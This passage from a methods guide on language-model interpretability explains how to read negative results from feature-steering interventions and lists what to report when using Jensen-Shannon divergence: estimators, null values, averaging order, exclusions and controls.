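A negative result is harder to interpret. The model may not use the quantity, but it is also possible that the change was too small, that another component compensated for it, or that the model had already copied the information to a later position. When Ma and colleagues steered with some of their features, benchmark results changed little. That fits their view that the features respond to wording, but it would be weak evidence without the insertion tests, because a single feature may contribute too little to affect a benchmark score. A negative result is stronger evidence if the same kind of intervention, at the same strength, changes the output when applied to something the model is known to use.

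### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a JSD or compare it with another one:

- The distributions compared, including what the outcomes are, the model, layer and token positions, and the number of independent prompts in each condition.
- The base of the logarithm, the weights of the conditions, and the maximum possible value.
- Whether the figure is the JSD, its square root or a normalised version.
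- The estimator, with the number of bins and how their edges were set, or the bandwidth, and whether the figure is only a lower bound.
- The null value, what the permutation test shuffled, and an interval for the estimate.
- The order of averaging, for example whether the average over prompts, heads or positions came before or after the divergence.
- Exclusions, such as an attention sink, inactive features or prompt pairs with a low baseline, and how many features and layers the search covered before the selection.
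- Controls, meaning the JSD within groups for likely confounds, the text-only baseline, the result on a second comparison set, and any intervention together with its matched control.
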